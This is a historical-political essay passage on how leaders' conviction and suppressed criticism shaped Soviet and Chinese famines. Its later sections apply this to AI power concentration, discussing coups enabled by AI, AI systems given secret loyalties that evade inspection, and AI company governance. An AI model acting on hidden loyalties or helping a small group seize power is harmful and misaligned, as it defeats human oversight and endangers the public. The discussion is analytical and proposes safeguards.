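The Bolshevik leaders were used to outvoting Lenin. In January 1918 most of them rejected the harsh peace with Germany that he wanted, and he got his way only after the German army advanced and he threatened to resign. At the party congress of March 1921, a group called the Workers' Opposition openly attacked the leadership. The congress banned factions, but it also elected the group's leader, Alexander Shlyapnikov, to the Central Committee. When Lenin tried to have him expelled that August, he could not get the two-thirds majority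 he needed.

According to Scott, the journalist Yang Jisheng shows that leaders on record as sharing Peng Dehuai's doubts, including Liu Shaoqi and Zhou Enlai, deferred to Mao one after another once he had condemned Peng. Scott compares them to courtiers. At a lower level, the post office in Xinyang held back more than 12,000 letters appealing for outside help. Ó Gráda adds that China had no Soviet-style secret police to monitor provincial officials. Such a force probably would not have helped, since Stalin's police told him about plots they had invented.

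Conviction does more damage when so little honest news gets through. Suppose that honest bad reports are three times as likely if a plan is failing as if it is working, and that officials write one a month. A leader who began 60 per cent sure of the plan will think it is probably failing after one report. A leader who began 99 per cent sure will need five. If every report arrives, his greater conviction costs his subjects four more months. If frightened officials stop nine reports out of ten, the doubter will take ten months to change his mind and the believer fifty, so conviction costs forty months. (A wise leader would also be suspicious of the silence, but most of these leaders took it as good news.)

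Democratic leaders can lose touch in the same way. Scott notes that so many dissenters resigned or lost their jobs during the Vietnam War that Lyndon Johnson heard mainly from people who thought the war was going well. But Johnson could not stop newspapers from reporting setbacks or a senator from challenging him for his party's nomination, and in March 1968 he announced that he would not run again, though the war continued for years.

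Lenin and Mao also differed in ways unrelated to their colleagues. Lenin faced armed sailors within sight of Petrograd, whereas most of the Chinese who starved did not rebel. Peng thought there had been less unrest than in Hungary in 1956 because China's workers and peasants were decent people. Lenin could also blame the civil war for his failed policy, but Mao had no such excuse. Mao had also led his party for over twenty years by then, and the effect of long power on him could explain the difference just as well as his colleagues' silence.

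Mao and Lenin may also have been more alike than the comparison suggests, since both responded faster to threats to their rule than to hunger in the villages. In July 1960 the food ministry reported that Beijing and Tianjin had four days of grain left and Shanghai had two. Mao's retreat began that autumn, and fear of hungry cities may have contributed to it as much as the report from Xinyang did. In August 1961 Zhou told the Central Committee that "we must tighten the countryside to protect the cities". Lenin had likewise continued the levy through months of peasant revolt before he gave it up.

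### Conviction that protected the system and helped to end it

Belief among Stalin's colleagues helped keep him in power. A carpenter and a group of army officers each came close to killing Hitler, but nobody made a serious attempt on Stalin's life. Kotkin gave Patel two main reasons. An official who proposed removing Stalin could not know whether his listener would report him, and the listener could not know whether the proposal was a police test. Cynics would have faced the same problem, but Stalin's colleagues also thought that only he could hold the revolution together and that removing him risked everything they had worked for, and some killed themselves instead.

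Belief also helped the party survive Khrushchev's 1956 speech denouncing Stalin. The speech could have discredited the whole system, but it let Communists blame one man and try again. Kotkin calls this a "second wind" that lasted until Gorbachev, who grew up politically under Khrushchev.

Gorbachev's conviction had the opposite effect, and a comparison with China in 1989 helps to explain why. Deng Xiaoping wanted markets but never doubted the party's right to rule. When protesters filled central Beijing that spring, he sent in the army, which killed at least several hundred people. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, refused to support martial law. Deng and other veterans dismissed him, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Gorbachev was also general secretary, but no group of veterans in Moscow could simply overrule him, so his belief in a humane socialism had far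 more effect than Zhao's scruples.

China's economy had been growing for a decade while the Soviet one was failing, and Deng did not have fifteen republics to hold together. Kotkin also thinks that no communist party can survive real political freedom, because open debate leads people to demand other parties. He cites Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. If he is right, a cynic who loosened controls as a tactic could have started the same collapse. But a cynic would probably have reversed course when his own position was in danger, and Gorbachev kept going until it was too late. The collapse also required other people to stop believing. In August 1991 the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament for the men trying to save the old system.

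Sincere belief in the goal therefore had different effects under different leaders. It led Stalin and Mao to continue policies that were killing millions, because hardly anyone could safely tell them they were wrong. Khrushchev was as hopeful as they were, but his colleagues could dismiss him. Gorbachev let newspapers and elected deputies attack his party, and his convictions then helped bring down the system he meant to save.

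Leaders also partly decide how much criticism reaches them, and their belief in their own right to rule affected this more than their belief in equality did. A leader who is certain that only his party may govern tends to treat critics as enemies, as does a leader who merely wants to keep his job. An official with bad news has the same reason to fear either of them.

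## Relying on the good intentions of AI leaders

Stalin and Mao depended on officials who were afraid to bring them bad news. A ruler who controlled a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, might need hardly any officials. People who write about AI disagree about whether he would treat his subjects better or worse, and they base their arguments partly on the history of dictators.

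### A secure ruler with an honest adviser

In August 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, published a debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. Both assumed that the first superintelligent systems might obey whoever controlled them, and asked how dangerous it would be for one person or a few people to have that control.

Herd argues that most suffering under dictators came from ignorance, incompetence and greed, and much less from cruelty for its own sake. In one of his examples, the party chief of the Soviet province of Ryazan promised Khrushchev in 1959 that he would triple meat production. He had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years, and he killed himself when the scheme collapsed. Herd thinks a superintelligent adviser would prevent such disasters and could also create enough wealth for a ruler to make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself.

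Herd also argues that secure power "purifies" a ruler's character. Every ruler so far could be overthrown, and many risked torture and death, so they had reason to be ruthless towards rivals. He thinks most people are at least slightly more kind than cruel, and that their kindness would prevail during decades of complete safety and honest advice. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and of a horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent.

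Herd would still prefer that nobody build a superintelligence until people understand it better. He thinks control by a few would be less bad than control by many, because anyone with such a system might invent a devastating weapon, and the first to use it could win everything. Preventing this would require watching everybody, which would concentrate power anyway.

He calls his own evidence thin. He says that psychological research supports him only indirectly, and that everything he knows about late Russian serfdom, his main historical example, comes from asking AI models. He also admits that his percentages are guesses.

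cousin_it replies that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium and an absolute ruler in the Congo, and the same man was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. Herd attributes the horrors in the Congo to greed for rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligence would not need. But cousin_it points out that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour either, and this did not protect them. He expects an ideological ruler to remake his subjects, as the Soviet leaders hoped to create a "New Soviet Man". He also doubts that such a ruler would keep an adviser who contradicted him.

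### Testing Herd on the communist cases

Mao's mistakes in 1958 support Herd, because false harvest reports helped persuade him that China had grain to spare. But when Peng Dehuai honestly criticized him in 1959, Mao removed him from his post. Stalin knew in 1932 that people in Ukraine were starving, and treated local officials' warnings as a sign of treason.

Herd could answer that Peng was a possible rival, whereas an AI adviser with no ambitions would give the ruler nothing to fear. This is a real difference, but the ruler would still have to trust the adviser. A ruler as sure of his policy as Stalin was of collective farms might decide that an enemy had tampered with the system. This suspicion would not be unreasonable, since developers might be able to give an AI system hidden loyalties.

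Greed explains little of what Stalin and Mao did. They lived in comfort, but they took grain mainly to feed cities and build industry. If a superintelligence could have supplied the food and machinery, they would have had much less reason to take grain from the villages. Abundance would have helped the victims of the Great Terror less, because Stalin did not have them killed to obtain scarce resources.

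The Terror is also a problem for the claim that security makes rulers better, because Stalin killed the most people after he had defeated his rivals. But he may not have felt secure in 1937, when he feared a war and an uprising behind the lines. His last years are a better test, because by 1946 he had won the war and his old rivals were long dead. He killed far fewer people in those years than in 1937–1938, but he had not become kind. When drought brought another famine, the state held grain in reserve and exported some, and by most estimates at least a million people died. In 1950 he had leading officials from Leningrad shot on false charges.

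Herd can reply that Stalin still feared the United States and his own colleagues. But if Stalin in 1946 doesn't count as secure, probably no ruler ever has, and we can't use history to test the claim that security makes rulers better.

Later Soviet leaders killed far fewer people once losing power no longer meant death, which gives Herd some support. But they were safe because colleagues who removed a leader would let him live, whereas Herd's ruler would be safe because nobody could ever remove him.

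Herd also argues that such a ruler could reconsider his mistakes for centuries. One reader objected that the ruler might do something irreversible first. If each year there is a 2 per cent chance that he asks his adviser to correct his moral errors, and a 1 per cent chance that he makes his present opinions permanent, he will make them permanent first in about one case in three, however long he lives.

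### Ruling without willing helpers

Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, as the KGB's special forces did in August 1991. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) examines how a small group could seize power if AI systems replaced these people. A leader might make an AI workforce loyal to himself alone, or someone might give AI systems a secret loyalty that inspectors could not easily find. A few people might also keep exclusive access to systems that were better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. The summary from Forethought, the researchers' institute, lists heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that such a coup could happen in established democracies.

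This forecast concerns AI systems that are better than people at the tasks that matter for seizing power, so past coups are only partial evidence for it. The proposed remedies have the advantage of working whether or not a leader means well. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access with several parties. They also want governments to supervise the projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

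Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, rejects rule by any one party, including a benevolent AI. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he argues that the United States has thrived because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were all saints or geniuses. He warns that fear of AI's dangers can persuade people that the good side must win and so must be in charge. He writes that violent revolutions often end in authoritarian regimes, and that centralised means may likewise fail to produce a decentralised future.

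The Bolsheviks fit this warning well, since they set up a dictatorship that was supposed to wither away but grew instead. The American example is weaker, because the same checks and balances coexisted with slavery for more than seventy years. Barak accepts that the risks of AI are real and wants investment in safeguards, but he does not explain how wide access would stop someone from building a catastrophic weapon, which is Herd's main worry.

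### What OpenAI's founders feared

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to benefit humanity by developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. Elon Musk was a co-founder and major donor. According to OpenAI, the founders had realised by 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive.

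On 20 September 2017, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent an email titled "Honest Thoughts". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning to Musk that the plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want this, but they thought his conduct in the negotiations showed that he did. They argued against creating a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose to, when they could create one that prevented it.

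Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that the email's senders also asked Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk answered the same day. He refused to keep funding them until they made "a firm commitment to stay", according to the text in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

OpenAI published the exchange while Musk was suing it, so it had reason to choose messages that embarrassed him. But Sutskever and Brockman wrote privately and risked losing their main donor, so their fear was probably sincere. They also had an interest in who owned the new company. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Brockman's stake is now worth about $30 billion.

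Their argument holds whether or not Musk was telling the truth about his intentions, because a man who does not want absolute power loses nothing if the company's rules deny it to him. Altman made a similar point when he testified in court in 2026 that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". The testimony helped his side of the case, so it is weak evidence of what he wants for himself.

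### How far the promises bind

A leader can abandon a stated intention and suffer only embarrassment, unless someone else has the power and a reason to hold him to it.

In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit company and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Altman said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

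SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) describes the replacement as a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The foundation's stake was worth $130 billion at the time. If profits become enormous, the foundation will receive only its share of them, whereas under the cap it would have received most of the profits above it. The company and its investors had reasons to want the cap gone. The public, which the cap was supposed to benefit, had no say except through state attorneys general, who negotiated over the restructuring.

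Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, had pledged to pause development if it could not make its systems adequately safe. It removed the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. That may be correct, but a company that simply did not want to lose business could have given the same reason, so the change is weak evidence of which motive mattered more. Anthropic had written the pledge itself and could withdraw it without asking a court or a regulator.

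On 29 September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The auditors could still make a broken promise public, if the companies let them see enough.

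Musk's suit against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to enforce even a legal obligation. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity, and OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. On 18 May 2026 a jury in California found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge dismissed the claims. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), because the verdict form had them skip that question if the claims were too late (Mondaq, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*).

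Musk announced an appeal but had not formally filed it months later. According to Mondaq, the judge had not yet entered the separate final judgment Musk had requested, and the two sides were in mediation over the whole case while his competition claims continued. His companies have also sued OpenAI in Texas under antitrust law, and Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that a jury will hear that case in March 2027.

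OpenAI did not rely on Musk's good intentions. In August 2026 it planned to stop supplying its models to a coding tool owned by his company SpaceX, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. By December the two companies had agreed on a new contract with stronger protections, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

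### How these companies differ from ruling parties

The heads of AI companies have not seized a state, closed newspapers or shot their opponents. They have competitors, and their customers and engineers can leave. The Soviet and Chinese leaders controlled the courts and the press, whereas Musk, the richest man in the world, had to persuade nine jurors and failed. The death tolls under Stalin and Mao are therefore no guide to what an AI executive would do under present laws.

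Patel nevertheless compares OpenAI's directors with the Old Bolsheviks who failed to stop Stalin. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within days he had returned and most of the directors had left. Patel concludes that people who move against a leader must not stop at half measures. The episode shows that a board's legal power to dismiss its chief executive may have little effect if employees and investors side with him. But two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, gave evidence at the 2026 trial, where witnesses described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Unlike Bukharin, they could testify without fearing for their lives or their families.

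AI leaders would be much more like ruling parties if AI systems replaced the people whose cooperation those leaders now need. Davidson and colleagues' safeguards would have to be in place before then. Lenin's opponents could not make him respect the Constituent Assembly once he had the soldiers to close it, and a court order would be just as useless against someone whose AI systems could overpower the police.
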